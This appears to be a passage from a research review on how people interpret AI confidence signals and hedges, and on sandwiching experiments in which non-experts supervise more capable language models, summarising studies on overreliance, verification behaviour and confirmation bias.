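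People also disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular chatbot users about designs that showed a confidence level under each answer. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, which is the meaning used in calibration. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so the user wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

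These readings lead to different behavior. Suppose a chatbot gives a drug's dose with 85% confidence. Someone who thinks 85% of the text is accurate might trust the dose and assume the mistake is in a minor detail. Someone who thinks the AI has checked the answer has no reason to check it again. Only the person who reads 85% as a probability knows that about one in seven such answers will be wrong. The interviews had only eight participants, all aged 16 to 29, so we cannot use them to estimate how common each reading is.

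### How people say they check answers

Several interviewees said they would use a confidence level to decide how much checking to do themselves. This would be sensible because they wouldn't need to know the right answer already. But when Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly, the least common ways to verify an answer were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. People more often searched online, read the sources the chatbot gave, or checked what other people had written.

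Of the 1,000 respondents, almost 95% said they verified answers sometimes but not always, 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did. They most wanted to know how uncertain an AI was when the stakes were high, with 79% saying this was important for health advice and 59% for everyday questions. Demand for confidence levels may be low partly because chatbots rarely display them.

The survey also suggests that people trust their own judgment of chatbots. Four in five respondents reported receiving an inaccurate answer in the past month, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether answers were accurate. But people can only count the errors they notice, so someone who has caught three mistakes and missed ten may conclude that they are good at catching them.

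### Confidence labels on right and wrong answers

Warren and colleagues then tested several designs on 5,151 American chatbot users. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds studying a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the conditions used a wrong answer. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg, and the wrong mathematical answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

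Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw source icons, a high or low confidence label, a more prominent version of the label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or sources with a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Participants who saw some form of confidence indicator rated answers 3.77 on average when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Their average ratings were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones, so both effects were small. Low-confidence answers still averaged above the middle of the scale, which fits Li and Steyvers's finding that people give an AI too much credit when its confidence is low.

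The format of the indicator also mattered little. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages led to slightly lower trust than "high" or "low" labels. Lower trust is not necessarily a fault, since a design that increases trust in wrong answers does harm. The researchers paired high and low confidence equally with right and wrong answers, so the experiment could show whether people respond to a signal but not whether a reliable one would make their beliefs more accurate.

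Participants were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, whichever confidence indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues also say that the indicators had weaker effects on medical questions, but their statistical tests do not clearly support this. The effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

After giving these ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right, and the differences between indicators disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Uncertainty signals may still be useful, since people need them before they know whether an answer is right. The earlier ratings are the relevant ones for non-experts, who may never find out.

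### What a confident error does to trust

One interviewee said they would be "very mad" about a confident wrong answer and would probably stop using AI. In the experiment, trust fell more after high-confidence errors than after low-confidence ones, but the extra drop was tiny compared with the effect of the answer being wrong. Part of that extra drop may have occurred because people had thought more highly of the confident answers to begin with.

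Repeated errors can do more lasting damage to users' trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence level. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result. The researchers simulated the AI, so the study's age matters less than it would for a test of a real model.

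In normal rounds, the AI's confidence was between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones, so any answer above 55% was right. After ten such rounds, one group saw five wrong answers at 70% to 100% confidence, and then the normal pattern returned. This group bet about 5 cents on average, against 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They also judged fewer answers correctly (78% against 89%) and won less money per round after the errors (4.0 cents against 5.2).

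People were slow to regain their trust even after they could read the signal again. When the researchers varied the number of errors the AI made confidently, participants who had seen five judged 90% of the last 20 answers correctly, compared with 92% in the group that saw none. But they bet an average of 5.3 cents, while the group that saw none bet 6.8. Their caution was understandable, since nobody had told them that the AI was reliable again.

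When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people bet less on both subjects, though the drop was larger for the subject with the errors (0.94 cents against 0.53). Betting less on the other subject is reasonable if errors in one are a sign of errors in the other, but it can be harmful if they are not. Five correct answers given with too little confidence also reduced trust, but by less than five confident errors did.

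Given enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a miscalibrated AI. In Li and Steyvers's experiment with the dots, participants who had an overconfident AI correctly judged whether its answers were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. They had learned that a stated confidence of 70% from this AI suggested a wrong answer. Learning was harder when the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence. In that group, 44% of participants had not learned the pattern by the later rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Some of the small open models that Mason and Anand tested had the same reversed pattern in their stated confidence.

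All of this learning depended on feedback about whether the AI was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without that feedback. Students answered 30 hard, two-option reasoning questions and got about half right. They then discussed four of them with GPT-4.5, a since-withdrawn OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer. In a fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's original answer. The table shows how often students switched to its answer in that fifth conversation.

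| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who saw the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The two columns come from separate experiments, but the pattern held in a third, where researchers randomly assigned 420 students to conditions, including whether they got feedback. In their first conversation, which was about a question they felt sure of, students were more likely to accept the model's answer when it was true. This difference disappeared in the last conversation of the first two experiments, which was about a question they were unsure of, as non-experts usually are.

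### From belief to catching errors

A person who believes a signal may still not change what they do. Suppose, as in the example of the 200 questions, that someone should act on an answer only if it has more than a five-in-six chance of being right. A hedge that lowers their belief in the answer from 98% to 86% will not stop them from acting, so it cannot prevent a mistake. A smaller drop, from 85% to 80%, will stop them and could prevent one. A fall in the average rating from 3.77 to 3.62 therefore cannot show how many people would act differently.

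People may also fail to use what they have been told about an AI's accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its predictions, they were right only 49.8% of the time, although they would probably have done much better by accepting all of them.

Ratings can also make people look more careful than they are. Jones and colleagues asked the students who received no feedback to rate how often the model had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0 for the model that was always wrong and 3.0 for the one that was always right, yet the students followed both models equally often. Sah and colleagues' participants were also warier of a confident adviser in their ratings than in their own estimates.

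Belief ratings are better at showing that a signal doesn't help people catch errors than at showing that it does. If people who see a signal rate right and wrong answers equally, they have no basis for deciding which ones to check or reject. If they rate the right answers higher, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation of matched wording, the signal could help them catch errors, but only an experiment in which they make those decisions can show whether it does.

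## Experiments on whether the signals help people catch errors

A person who doubts an AI's answer can reject it, check it or decline to answer. But people check and decline less once an AI has offered an answer, so an uncertainty signal has to counteract that tendency.

### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how strong the tendency is when people see no uncertainty signal. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions. The language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong, so the results concern only wrong advice.

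In the second experiment, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across the groups not paid for accuracy, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI therefore led people to answer questions they would have declined, and to give wrong answers to some they would have got right on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

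Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether money would make people more careful. Paid participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the last experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| No AI, paid | 39% | 27% | 34% |
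| AI, unpaid | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| AI, paid | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Payment doubled the share of right answers among people with AI, but they still did much worse than people without it. At those rates, a paid participant with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for one without. When people had to request the advice, payment also made them request it less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in one experiment). Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to encourage people to decline to answer when AI was available, but they found no evidence of this.

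Participants could not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone used to those models had some reason to trust the advice. Nobody has tested whether the rate of declining falls as far when the advice is usually right, and following it would often be sensible then. Still, the paid participants did better with equally bad advice, so people had some ability to resist it but needed a reason to do so, which an uncertainty signal might provide.

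### Hedges on medical answers

Kim and colleagues tested whether hedges help people catch an AI's errors. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. In two of those groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group and impersonal for the other. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

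| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Nearly all of the gain from first-person hedges came from reduced overreliance, since accuracy rose by 15 points on questions the AI got wrong and by only 2 on those it got right. But overreliance was still common, and people answered the questions the AI got wrong more accurately when they hadn't seen its answers.

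The questions had only two options, so someone who vaguely distrusted a "yes" and chose "no" counted the same as someone who had found the answer in a medical source. The 48% therefore does not measure how many participants knew the right answer.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they gave no clue to which answers were wrong, but participants responded to them anyway. In the first-person group, when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 52% of the time if it hedged and 44% if it did not. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy by three or four points. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the AI was right. Neither group was significantly more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones.

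People who saw first-person hedges seem to have done better partly because they were warier in general. Even when the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, they answered 44% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for people who never saw hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges also got 33% right in these cases, so impersonal hedges did not make them warier of unhedged answers. But first-person hedges made people less inclined to use the system (2.9 on a five-point scale, against 3.3 without hedges), which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid them.

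Accurate hedges might have helped more. If every wrong answer had a hedge and no right answer did, and people reacted to each as they did in the experiment, accuracy would have been about 72% for the first-person group and 71% for the impersonal one. These estimates average the figures for hedged errors and unhedged right answers. The same calculation gives 71% for the group without AI. Such hedges would therefore have undone the harm from the AI's errors without making people more accurate than they were with a search engine. This estimate may be too low, because people might respond more strongly to hedges that had proved reliable, and someone who worked out that every hedge marked an error could have answered all eight questions correctly.

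### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted their eight questions from the same medical collection, and the AI's answers were again right on four and wrong on four. In this study, though, the uncertainty shown to participants came from the model itself. Each of the four groups had 48 people, who could open the AI's links or search the web. The table shows how often participants accepted the AI's answer and how often their own final answer was right.

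| Uncertainty signal | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the signals reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Word-level shading significantly raised acceptance overall, by about six points for both right and wrong answers. People shown the whole-answer score accepted slightly fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones, but those differences could be due to chance. The differences in accuracy were not significant either.

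Villavicencio and colleagues think word-level cues reassured people. Readers who see a few shaded words may assume that the unshaded ones are correct. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

Other experiments with highlighting had better results, though often with drawbacks. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors. It also cites work in which word-level cues reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell when to rely on the AI. Warren and colleagues describe a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more right answers, both of which would also happen if people trusted all the AI's answers less.

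Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy did not improve because language models are often overconfident and the questions were hard. The uncertainty scores give some support to the first reason. A person who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% and accepted the rest would have got five or six of the eight questions right. People who saw the scores averaged 4.9, and those who did not averaged 5.3. Following the scores exactly would therefore have added little to what people achieved by searching. Consistent with the second reason, one participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident but got only half of the questions right.

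### Whether doubt leads people to check

Checking is often the most useful response to doubt for a non-expert, but the step-level scores made people check less. People who saw the scores opened the AI's links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no scores. The display broke the answer into arguments for and against, and some people seem to have treated this breakdown as a substitute for checking. One said they did not verify the answer because the tool had summarised the key information.

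The step-level group searched more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%), whereas people without scores showed no significant difference. But the two groups accepted wrong answers equally often. A search helps only if the person can find a relevant page and understand it.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, first-person hedges increased searching. Participants said they had used their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The hedges restored only a small part of the searching that the AI had displaced. People without the AI relied on a search for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

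Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for similar behaviour in 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. They classed a user's next message as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", and as challenging if it disputed the answer. When the chatbot had made a claim that a user could check, 29% of replies checked or challenged the answer. Both were more common after answers with uncertain language, and the association was slightly stronger for checking.

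This fits the idea that hedges prompt people to check, but the evidence is weak. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would check the answers anyway. Biswas and Lin also could not see web searches or tell whether the answers were right. They only saw users check by asking the same chatbot again, and it may repeat its mistake. Users often had little else to go on, since about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address.

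### Confidence labels on puzzles with five options

When a task has more than two options, researchers can measure whether people reject a wrong answer separately from whether they find the right one. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, then saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted half the suggestions to be right. The label matched the suggestion on eight puzzles (high confidence for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

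Accuracy rose by 20 points after participants saw the suggestion when the label matched, and by 2 points when the label was reversed. Fregosi and colleagues use two indices to separate the effects of right and wrong suggestions. On both, 1 means that harmful and helpful responses were equally common, and higher numbers are worse.

| What happened | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
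| The suggestion was wrong, and people who had been right gave up their answer (automation bias) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| The suggestion was right, and people who had been wrong did not adopt it (conservatism bias) | 5.96 | 0.53 |

High AI confidence in a wrong suggestion made people more likely to abandon a right answer, but most still kept it. Low confidence in a right suggestion did more harm, because people who had been wrong usually kept their answer. An AI that hedged everything would therefore be much less useful to people who know less than it does.

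The 20-point gain probably has little to do with catching errors. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% of the puzzles right, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Someone who rejected a wrong suggestion therefore still had to choose among four other options with little idea which was right. Most of the gain must have come from accepting correct suggestions with high confidence.

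Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the figure also compares different puzzles. Some of the difference could reflect how hard the puzzles were. Because everyone saw labels, the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

### Sources and contradictions

An AI can link to its sources so that people can check answers they doubt. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested sources and explanations with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-option factual questions with help from an AI that answered half of them correctly. Participants could open the AI's sources but were not supposed to search for themselves. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

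| What came with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often, whether or not it was right. Sources improved accuracy both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people did best with sources and no explanation, and adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of the sources, perhaps because a fluent explanation made them seem unnecessary.

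Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 37% of the time when they had opened a source and 24% of the time when they had not opened any of the available ones. This difference may overstate how much opening a source helps, because more careful people are probably more likely to open one. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The test was favourable because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links a chatbot gives.

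Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 430 million for the continent and 213 million for Brazil, which is roughly half. People got 30% of questions right when the AI's wrong explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 17% when it was consistent. A non-expert can use this cue because noticing the contradiction in the Brazil example takes arithmetic but no knowledge of Brazil.

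But people cannot count on a wrong explanation containing a contradiction. Only three of the 12 did, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may also have been easier. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. Unlike a percentage, this signal would have a basis that people could see.

### What knowledge of the subject adds

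*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones within the same confidence band.

This suggests that uncertainty signals should help people who know something about the subject more than people who know nothing. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like the opposite pattern. The researchers asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs, choosing from six labels. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's ranking of the labels. Half also saw the probability the AI gave each label.

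| Photographs | People alone | With the AI's ranking | With ranking and probabilities | AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

Participants said they knew less about plants (2.0 on a six-point scale) than about animals (3.4). The probabilities improved accuracy significantly on plants (by seven points) but not on animals (by four), though these gains are not very different. Within each category, people who rated their knowledge higher gained neither more nor less than others. The experiment therefore does not establish that the benefit depends on knowledge. The participants were also not real experts, and people sometimes misjudge how much they know.

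Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues do not report separate results for right and wrong AI labels, but their overall results suggest that the probabilities may have helped mainly by persuading people to follow the AI more often. Both groups knew which label the AI preferred, and choosing it every time would have scored 58% on plants. People who saw only the ranking scored 12 points below that, and people who saw the probabilities scored 5 points below it.

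If so, the signal reduced underreliance without helping anyone catch an error. That is still a benefit, but it would disappear if people already followed the AI, as they did in the film experiments. On animals, the probabilities also lowered the confidence of people who thought they knew a lot and raised it among those who thought they knew little.

### Why the results differ

The medical hedges were random, the puzzle labels were wrong almost as often as they were right, and the uncertainty scores from gpt-4o-mini were moderately useful. A random signal can only change how much people trust the AI overall. Lowering that trust can still raise accuracy if people trusted the AI too much to begin with, which is likely when researchers choose questions so that the AI fails on half of them.

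The share of wrong answers therefore affects whether a signal seems to work. The next table applies the accuracy rates from the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues to AIs that are right more often, on the assumption that people would react to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| How often the AI is right | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | Always accepting the AI's answer |
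|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 61% | 69% | 50% |
| 70% | 74% | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| 90% | 77% | 83% | 86% | 90% |

The benefit of adding hedges shrinks from 8 points to 3 as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would do best by accepting every answer. The hedges would still prevent some serious errors, but this would add little to the score in an experiment that counts right answers.

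Whether people could search, and how readily they did, also matters. When participants could use only the AI's own sources, they correctly answered 17% to 32% of the questions it got wrong. In the two medical experiments, where they could search freely, they correctly answered 33% to 48%. The questions differed, so search may not explain the whole gap.

Participants in the medical experiments also differed in how cautious they were to begin with, and a warning is less likely to help people who are already suspicious. Without any signal, people answered correctly on 33% of the questions the AI got wrong in the 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues, and on 48% in the newer one by Villavicencio and colleagues. The newer participants caught as many errors without a signal as the earlier ones did with first-person hedges. To explain the higher rate, Villavicencio and colleagues point to growing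 awareness that chatbots make mistakes, the prominent search tools on the screen and their participants' university degrees.

All the experiments that displayed uncertainty required participants to choose an answer. Only Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline, and they displayed no uncertainty. Declining to answer is one of the few ways a non-expert can benefit from an uncertainty signal without finding the right answer, so the experiments that displayed uncertainty may have missed some of its benefit.

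## Sandwiching experiments with non-expert supervisors

Most participants in the display experiments saw a fixed answer and signal, and could not question the AI about either. A supervisor could ask the AI to define a term, or could rephrase the question or start a new chat to see whether the answer changes. Sandwiching experiments test how well non-experts do when they can question a model that knows more than they do.

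### The design

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes looking for tasks that a model can do better than some people but worse than others. The less capable people try to get the best possible work out of the model, and the more capable people provide the standard for judging it. In one example, people who can't code supervise a model that writes short programs. Their method works if the programs are as good as those produced under expert supervision.

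The experts must not help until it is time to score the result. In the discussion below the post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's condition that no data from the experts should enter the training process. People who supervise an AI that surpasses every human will have no experts to consult, so a method that depends on expert help would be useless to them. Supervisors in a sandwiching experiment also work without expert help, but the researchers can find out afterwards where the non-experts went wrong.

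Applying the results of these experiments to future models depends on Cotra's expectation that a method that has worked in several fields, for people at several levels of ability, will keep working when a model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That is plausible for a small increase in ability but much less certain for a large one. Another commenter doubted that the problem would be easy to solve even in experiments. The commenter gave the example of business owners who know no law and have to rely on lawyers to draft contracts, and thought that centuries of practice had not enabled them to do as well as owners who know the law.

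Most of what researchers know about these scalable oversight methods still comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, with answer keys in place of experts. They used questions from MMLU, a collection drawn from high-school, university and professional exams, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with an Anthropic model, now long obsolete, and a different 100 without it. When using the model, they could chat with it freely and reset the chat at any time.

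| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model did much better than people alone or the model alone, though not as well as experts. The experiment was small, with five people per question set, and the researchers dropped the best performer from each. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, so they knew too much or were too skilled to count as non-experts. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real supervisors would not. This could have taught them which ways of questioning the model worked, but their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7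 points between the first and second halves.

Access to the model made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On the reading questions, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 77%.

Combining the four participants' votes made the result far too confident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 errors were among these near-certain answers, so a supervisor who checked only the 16 less certain answers would have found about six. The researchers combined the votes by multiplying the participants' probabilities, which treats them as independent. But all four had consulted the same model,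 so Goldman's warning about counting followers as separate experts applies here too.

Participants said they asked the model for specific facts before asking about the question as a whole, and presented each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new chat. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the reading questions, they asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer and then looked for the quotation in the story, which let them check the model against a source they could understand.

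### Answering what you know and deferring otherwise

Bowman and colleagues thought such tactics contributed to the gains. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation. On the exam questions, longer conversations ended in right answers less often, whereas we might expect the opposite if questioning the model exposed its errors. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, participants were most accurate when they sent the model no messages.

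Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A small calculation shows how well this could work. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess among four options on the others. Their score alone is then

k + (1 − k) × 0.25

k has to be about 43% for this to equal 57.2%, the score people got. With the model's help, they still answer that 43% themselves and accept the model's answers to the other 57%, of which it gets 57.2% right. The total is about 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that people with the model scored.

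This strategy scores 18 points higher than either people or the model alone, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model's answers are right. People avoid the model's errors on questions they could already answer and accept every error on the rest. A supervisor could therefore score well without being able to detect errors in unfamiliar subjects.

The close match does not prove that participants used the strategy. The calculation assumes that people are always right when they think they know the answer, and that the model is equally accurate whether or not they know it. People may also have asked more about hard questions, which would link long conversations to wrong answers even if the questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gains. They found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the reading questions, where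 people were unlikely to know an answer before consulting the story or the model. The gains on those questions probably came more from looking things up in the text.

If people do use this strategy, the gain shrinks as models improve. If people know a fraction k of the answers and the model's accuracy is m, people with the model score k + (1 − k)m, which is k(1 − m) more than the model alone. The next table gives the combined score for k = 43% and k = 10%.

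| Model alone | People know 43% | People know 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 61% |
| 75% | 86% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 94% | 91% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

A better model makes fewer errors for people to avoid, and people can answer fewer of the harder questions themselves. The table probably overstates the strategy's benefit, because a better model is likely to learn most of what ordinary people know. Its remaining errors would then be mainly on questions that people can't answer either. People may already have little room to improve on the AI's answers, since *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items.

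### Law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants would know little about. In the extended version, also called *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5 but not search the web. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and taught them the tactics from the first sandwiching experiment.

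Participants got 55% right before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly less than the model's 75%. By the arithmetic above, a score of 55% on two-option questions means people knew about 10% of the answers. If they had used that knowledge and deferred to the model on the rest, they would have scored about 77.5%. So they lost several points by disagreeing with the model at the wrong times.

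The conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough to reject the wrong ones. Participants moved towards the model's original answer whether it was right or wrong, but moved further when it was right. For someone who started at even odds, the average shift would have led to 82% confidence in a right answer and 69% in a wrong one, so they would still have chosen the wrong answer.

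Even so, people ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations to find out why:

- In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both.
- In 20, the model supported the right answer this time and did not clearly contradict itself.
- In the other 12, the person had found nothing useful, entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer or used an outside source.

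Questioning therefore helped people overcome about a fifth of the model's errors. There were only two options, so someone who stopped trusting the model's argument for one could switch to the other.

Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had generated for both options before they questioned it. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the planned tests showed no significant overall benefit. In an exploratory comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the arguments helped where the model's original answer was wrong and caused no comparable loss where it was right.

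Reading both sides seems to have made people warier in general, as random first-person hedges did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Starting from even odds, the average shift would have left them about 74% confident in the model's answer, compared with 83% for people who had not read the arguments. The people who read the arguments had worse Brier scores, probably because they trusted the model less and it was right three times out of four.

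The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. One participant's conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Because this was the best of many attempts, some of the improvement could be luck. Recchia and colleagues also think that this person's long exchanges worked mainly by giving the model more chances to reconsider, which newer models already do when they reason before answering.

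### Twenty minutes of online research

The second experiment gave people more time and a way to check answers. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects and were paid at least $17.50 per question. For each question, they estimated the probability that each option was right, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI before giving a final estimate. GPT-4 chose which option to argue for, which is called open consultancy. In consultancy with assigned answers, the AI typically has to argue for the wrong option half the time.

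GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. People who saw its answer and did their own research scored 74%. Another group also received six questions that GPT-4 had generated to help them check its answer, and they scored 73%. A separate group of ten people who did the research without AI also scored 73%. So people who did research scored about the same with or without GPT-4's answer, and no group beat GPT-4 alone.

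Scores varied much more among researchers without AI than among the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. The two best researchers without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw GPT-4's answers, while the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong researchers' scores towards GPT-4's own 75%. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the study did not assign them at random.

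Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Participants' notes help explain why. One found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and concluded it must be correct. Another, who could not follow the legal issue, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

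Even an unbiased person should become somewhat more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose a person is 75% sure of an answer, and their search would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time but never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing, they should become 81% sure, even if the answer is wrong. But if the search would expose a wrong answer only 5% of the time, finding nothing should raise their confidence only to 76%. A layperson with 20 minutes to research evidence law may be closer to the second case. It is a mistake to treat a search that was unlikely to find the problem as a serious test. The experiment did not measure how likely each search was to expose a wrong answer, so it cannot show how much of the rise in confidence was excessive.

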